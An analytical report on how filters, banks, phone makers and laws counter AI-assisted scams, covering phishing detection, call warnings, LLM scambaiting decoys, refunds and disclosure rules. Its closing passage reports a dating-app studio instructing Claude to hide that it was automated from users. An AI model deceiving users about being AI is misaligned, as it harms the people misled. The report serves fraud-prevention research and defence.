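A scammer who runs an open-weight model still has to deliver messages, keep the victim's trust and collect the money. Email services, phone makers, banks and governments can intervene at those points without knowing whether a model wrote the text.

### Filters after the spelling mistakes have gone

Clumsy language once helped people and software spot phishing, and research reviewed in *SoK* found fewer spelling and grammar errors in LLM-written phishing. But filters also check who sent a message, whether that sender has written to the recipient before, where the links lead and how the sender distributes the emails. An LLM can reword an email 10,000 times, but every version has to send the victim to a page or account the scammer controls.

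Scammers also reuse phone numbers, email addresses, web domains and other infrastructure. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) examined 102,054 scam reports sent to the Better Business Bureau and linked over 30% of them to campaigns that shared such infrastructure. The largest campaign accounted for 3,809 reports and used all 18 scam stories the researchers identified. A filter that recognised the campaign's phone numbers could have blocked many different stories.

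In August 2025, attackers used a small business's hijacked email account to send an attachment disguised as a PDF. An LLM had probably written the attachment's code, which hid its instructions in strings of ordinary business words. According to Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025), the company's filter blocked the campaign. The clues included emails addressed to their own sender with the real recipients hidden, an attachment that led to a domain already linked to phishing, and the elaborate code itself. This is Microsoft's own account of one campaign it caught, so it can't show how many the filter misses.

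Sender checks such as DMARC don't stop attackers who register their own domain, as *PiMRef* (2025) points out. The paper proposes checking an email's claims against outside facts instead, which works however well an LLM has written the email. A link that led to a harmless page on delivery can also lead to a fake login page later, so Microsoft (2026) scans links when the email arrives and again when someone clicks.

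Link checks seem to work much less well for text messages. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 175,430 scam exchanges that people had posted on Reddit between 2020 and 2025. They looked up 31,288 links from these exchanges on VirusTotal, which combines results from many antivirus products. Nobody had ever submitted 22,344 of the links for analysis, and no product had flagged 5,729 of the rest. At least one product had flagged the remaining links, about 10% of the total, as malicious.

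### Scams with no link to check

*An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) examined text messages that people in the UK had forwarded to their mobile operators' reporting number, and found that most of the scams had no web address. Such texts get past the operators' filters, which are better at detecting malicious links. Some were as short as "Hi", which contains nothing a text filter could identify as a scam. Texts sent through Apple's iMessage or its Android equivalent, RCS, bypass the operators' filters.

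In the Reddit collection, scams that ask for a reply grew by about 100% a year, compared with 57% for scams that ask for a click. Some of that growth must come from more people posting the scam messages they receive. The sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 coincided with the spread of ChatGPT, but Lu and Butler couldn't tell which messages AI had written.

They also asked four models whether each text looked like a scam. Llama 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of the scams and wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless conversations. GPT-5 missed 18.8%. A model specially trained to detect fraud wrongly flagged 60.2% of the harmless conversations, which would make it useless on a phone. All four had the most trouble with "wrong number" scams.

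Even Llama's false alarm rate may be higher in practice, because the harmless examples came from a collection of general conversations built for AI research, and a real text from a stranger who has mistyped a number looks much more like a scam. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a detector that follows a whole conversation, keeping summaries of earlier messages to reduce computation. It still raised occasional false alarms, particularly on harmless wrong-number chats. The summaries can also lose small details that would add up to a warning over several weeks.

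### When the bank calls the customer

Ma and colleagues designed a scam detector for the conversation a bank has with a customer after flagging an unusual payment. As the customer explains who asked for the money and why, the detector suggests to the bank's employee which type of scam it might be. Because it doesn't need the scammer's messages, it works the same way whether the customer was talking to a person or a chatbot, and whichever app they used.

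The researchers trained the detector first on scam reports, then on customer-service conversations. It identified the correct tactic, out of six broad ones, 84.4% of the time, compared with 72.1% for GPT-5.4 given a few examples. It picked the exact scam story, out of 18, about 75% of the time. Accuracy was 56–58% when the customer first mentioned something revealing, and rose by 11 to 16 percentage points after one more reply.

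The 1,115 conversations are synthetic, although the paper's abstract calls them "real-world". A security company generated them from real fraud investigations because banks couldn't share customers' calls. Actual customers may be vaguer, or may lie because the scammer has coached them. The accuracy figures also measure how well the detector distinguishes one type of scam from another, not the share of scams a bank would stop, which depends on the bank noticing the payment first.

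### Warnings on the phone

Some phones can now warn users during a call if the caller talks in ways typical of fraud. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a model that does this on the phone itself, so the conversation never leaves the device. A similar feature in the Google Messages app looks for the gradual manipulation used in romance-baiting. The call feature is off until the user turns it on, and it never runs on calls with saved contacts. These limits protect privacy, but a victim who has been talking to a romance scammer for a month has probably saved the number, in which case the feature won't run on their calls. Much of the conversation also takes place on other companies' encrypted apps.

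The most detailed field results come from South Korea, where the telecoms company KT launched call warnings in January 2025. Commsrisk reports an early accuracy of 90.3%, based on 1,528 flagged calls that KT was able to verify. The figure seems to be the share of those flagged calls that really were scams. It doesn't cover scam calls that KT never flagged. According to Asia Business Daily, KT admitted that it had also flagged some genuine calls about bills and debts, but didn't say how many.

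KT estimated that the service had prevented losses of about 16 billion won (roughly $11 million). The company had confirmed that 392 of the calls came from numbers on a police blacklist or from people posing as police or prosecutors, and the average loss per case in 2024 was about 41 million won. Multiplying the two gives 16 billion, so KT apparently assumed that all 392 people would have lost the average amount without a warning. Most people hang up on scammers without help, so the true saving was probably far smaller.

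KT said it prevented 3,000 scams out of 46.8 million calls in 2025 and reached 97.2% accuracy by the last quarter, according to Kim (2026), *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time*. Because only one call in 15,600 led to a prevented scam, even a low rate of false alarms matters. If the software had wrongly flagged one call in 1,000, it would have raised 46,800 false alarms, about 16 for every scam it prevented.

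KT has also worked with the police to block suspected scammers' numbers across its network. Digital Today reports that phishing complaints to police fell 25%, from 10,496 in the six weeks before the blocking began to 7,843 in the six weeks after. A large effect is plausible because blocking a number protects people who would have ignored a warning. But there was no comparison group, and the time of year could explain part of the fall, since Korean officials expect these crimes to surge around holidays.

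### Decoys that pose as victims

For scambaiting, defenders use an LLM with an invented life story as a decoy, hoping the scammer will reveal a bank account, cryptocurrency address, phone number or fake trading site. Banks and police can then act against these.

*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) analysed five months of email exchanges in which a system wrote to 2,638 addresses known to belong to scammers. Of these, 48.7% replied. In 466 cases (17.7% of all addresses, or roughly a third of those that replied), the scammer supplied details of an account for receiving money, half of them within 3.3 days.

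For the last 34 days, people could edit the LLM's replies before sending them. They left 69% unchanged, and the share of scammers who revealed an account barely changed. The average time scammers took to reveal one was 3.8 days, down from 8.9 in the unedited phase. The editing may have had little to do with this, because the unedited phase lasted 120 days, which gave slow scammers much more time to answer and raise the average.

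Romance-baiters take longer to reveal anything useful. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM system that posed as 37 invented people with social media accounts and waited for scammers to approach. In seven weeks, 4,725 accounts did, and the system talked to 568 of them. It moved to WhatsApp when they asked, sent AI-generated selfies and delayed its replies. The longest conversation ran to 487 messages over 46 days. Scammers revealed some useful detail in 16.9% of conversations, but gave cryptocurrency addresses in only 2.9%, typically after more than 70 messages. The LLM cost about $2 a day at its busiest, although people had to approve the more sensitive steps and check each conversation regularly.

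The transcripts are useful even when no account appears in them. An automated classifier found attempts to be likeable in 95.7% of the conversations and urgency in only 6.7%, which helps explain why filters that look for threats and deadlines miss these scams.

Most of these scammers also checked whether they were talking to a real person. They asked directly or requested a selfie, which happened in a fifth of conversations. If decoys become common, scammers will have more reason to check.

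*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* models that contest. The scammer begins with some probability p that the other person is a genuine victim, and updates it after every reply using Bayes' rule:

new p = P(reply | victim) × p ÷ [P(reply | victim) × p + P(reply | decoy) × (1 − p)]

Suppose a scammer is 70% sure that a victim is real, then gets an odd answer that 10% of victims and 30% of decoys would give. The scammer should now be only 44% sure, and a second such answer would lower that to 21%. A scammer who gives up on a real victim loses a payment, while one who trusts a decoy may lose a mule account. A decoy that pushes for bank details learns more if the scammer is careless, but a careful scammer will recognise it as a decoy.

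In the simulations, scamming stopped being profitable when somewhere between 55% and 60% of the people scammers talked to were decoys. Decoys collected the most account details when their share was about 45%, because above that scammers became suspicious and abandoned most conversations. Scammers still succeeded with real victims about half the time across most of the range of decoy shares, but they lost money because they met fewer victims.

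Reaching the 58% threshold would take about 1.4 decoys for every real person in conversation with a scammer, far more than anyone has yet attempted. The threshold also depends on invented payoffs. Cheap AI makes it harder to reach because each conversation with a decoy wastes less of the scammer's money. When the researchers cut the scammer's conversation costs to an eighth, scammers stopped abandoning conversations, and the share of chats in which decoys obtained accounts rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. But the scammers' average profit also rose by more than a third. Decoys seem more promising for finding mule accounts than for wasting scammers' time.

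The researchers also conclude that decoys gain the advantage if both sides improve at the same pace, but their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They score the decoys' ability to imitate victims and the scammers' ability to detect decoys from 0 to 1, and in every "equal pace" case after the starting point, the decoys score higher, such as 0.75 against 0.5.

### Training and warnings

Organisations have long tried to teach people to recognise phishing, usually by sending fake phishing emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks. Large trials suggest this does little. Grant Ho and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health through ten fake campaigns over eight months, and reported in 2025 that trained staff had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained staff. Three-quarters of those who saw the lesson spent a minute or less on it. In an earlier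 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company, researchers from ETH Zurich found that such lessons could even make people more likely to click, perhaps because they felt the company was protecting them.

The Zurich experiment had better results with warnings on suspicious emails and a button for reporting them. A few alert employees could identify a new campaign early enough to protect everyone else, which matters more if AI removes the obvious mistakes that training teaches people to look for.

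A warning can also appear just before the victim pays. Scammers who pose as a bank often persuade people to share their phone screen during a call. If someone sharing their screen opens a participating bank's app while talking to an unknown number, Android displays a warning and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* reports that a British pilot helped "thousands" of people end such calls. Google doesn't say how many people saw the warning and carried on, or compare those who saw it with those who didn't, so the size of the effect is unknown. The pause may break the panic that an urgent call creates, but it is unlikely to change the mind of someone two months into a romance scam.

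In some cases, banks can avoid relying on the customer to recognise a scam. Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* explains that when a call seems to come from a participating bank, the phone can check with the bank's app whether the call is genuine and hang up if it isn't. The check doesn't depend on how convincing the script or cloned voice is.

### Slowing, checking and refunding payments

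Banks have three main ways to protect customers who send money to a scammer themselves.

Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Singapore went further in July 2025, when it gave the police power to restrict the bank account of someone who appears to be sending money to a scammer and won't be persuaded to stop. The first order lasts up to 30 days. The Singapore power is one of the few measures designed for victims who trust the scammer completely, but it also lets the police, who may be wrong, stop adults from spending their own money.

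Banks can also check the name on the receiving account. Britain introduced this check, called confirmation of payee, in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a version since October 2025. The check exposes a scammer who gives a company's name with somebody else's account number. A scammer can get round it by opening an account in a matching name or by giving the victim an excuse for the mismatch, and an LLM can generate many such excuses.

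The strongest measure is requiring banks to refund victims. Since 7 October 2024, British rules have usually required banks to reimburse people tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for mule accounts, which previously cost it very little. Banks can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

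Britain's Payment Systems Regulator reported that victims got back 88% of the money lost in cases covered by the rules during the first nine months. The largest American banks behind Zelle had refunded only 12% of such cases.

Refunds clearly help victims, but it is less clear that they reduce fraud. According to the banking association UK Finance, losses to scams in which customers sent the money fell by 2% in 2024, to £450.7 million, and the number of cases fell by 20%. In the first half of 2025, the first full six months under the new rules, losses were 12% higher than a year earlier. Other things also changed, so these figures can't show what would have happened without refunds. Australia's reported scam losses fell by about a quarter in 2024 without any general duty to refund victims.

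The rules also don't cover much of romance-baiting. They exclude international transfers and cryptocurrency payments, and they may not cover a victim who moves money to their own account at an exchange before sending it to a fake platform.

### What platforms must do

Laws in several places also give platforms duties over scams and hate speech, and these apply whether or not AI wrote the content.

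| Law | Scams | Hate speech | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms must act on reports of illegal content; the largest must also assess and reduce the risk of its spreading | The same duties, if EU or national law makes the speech illegal | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | Since March 2025, platforms must assess the risk of fraud and take steps to reduce it | The same duties for offences such as stirring up racial hatred | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
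| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Banks, telecoms companies and platforms must prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams once the government brings their sector under the law | Not covered | More than A$50 million |

The European law doesn't allow governments to require platforms to monitor everything users post, so enforcement largely depends on someone reporting the content. Scammers may collect money through a fraudulent advertisement before anyone reports it. The British law doesn't cover ordinary email and text messages, which carry most phishing.

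The Australian framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, is broader because it treats a scam as a chain running from the platform through the phone network to the bank. The EU moved in a similar direction in November 2025, when negotiators agreed on payment rules that would make platforms compensate banks for some frauds if the platforms knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This would give platforms that earn money from scam advertisements a financial reason to refuse them.

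Hate speech laws have a narrower reach, since much of what the UN's definition covers is legal. Detectors often miss polite arguments for excluding a group, and these arguments may break no law. The US Constitution also protects most hateful speech, though platforms can still ban it under their own rules.

### Why disclosure rules mostly bind honest companies

Some laws require companies to disclose that their chatbots are AI. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires companies to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. It also requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect the mark, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give systems already on the market more time to comply with this requirement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

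California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in the state into thinking it is human in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. The law defines a bot as an account whose actions or posts are all or nearly all automated, so a scam worker who pastes in ChatGPT's replies by hand probably isn't using a bot under the law.

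A scammer has little reason to obey either law requiring chatbots to identify themselves, because doing so would end the scam, and the extra penalty hardly matters to someone already committing fraud. In the United States, wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, or 30 if it affects a financial institution, and prosecutors don't need to prove that AI was involved. Members of Congress proposed heavier penalties for AI-assisted fraud in November 2025, but a longer sentence won't deter the boss of a scam compound whom American police can't arrest.

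A legitimate company will usually comply because it has an address, customers and assets that a regulator can reach. The European rule could even bind people who fight scams with decoys, which are useless if they must reveal what they are. The rule exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, but a decoy run by a private company might not qualify.

Disclosure rules are most useful against businesses that operate openly but deceive their customers. The Chinese studio that filled its dating apps with AI personas sold the apps to the public and instructed Claude never to reveal that it was automated. A regulator might struggle to prove that each user had lost money to fraud, but under a disclosure rule it would only need to show that the company had hidden its use of AI. App stores could then remove the apps even if the regulator could not take action against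 the studio.
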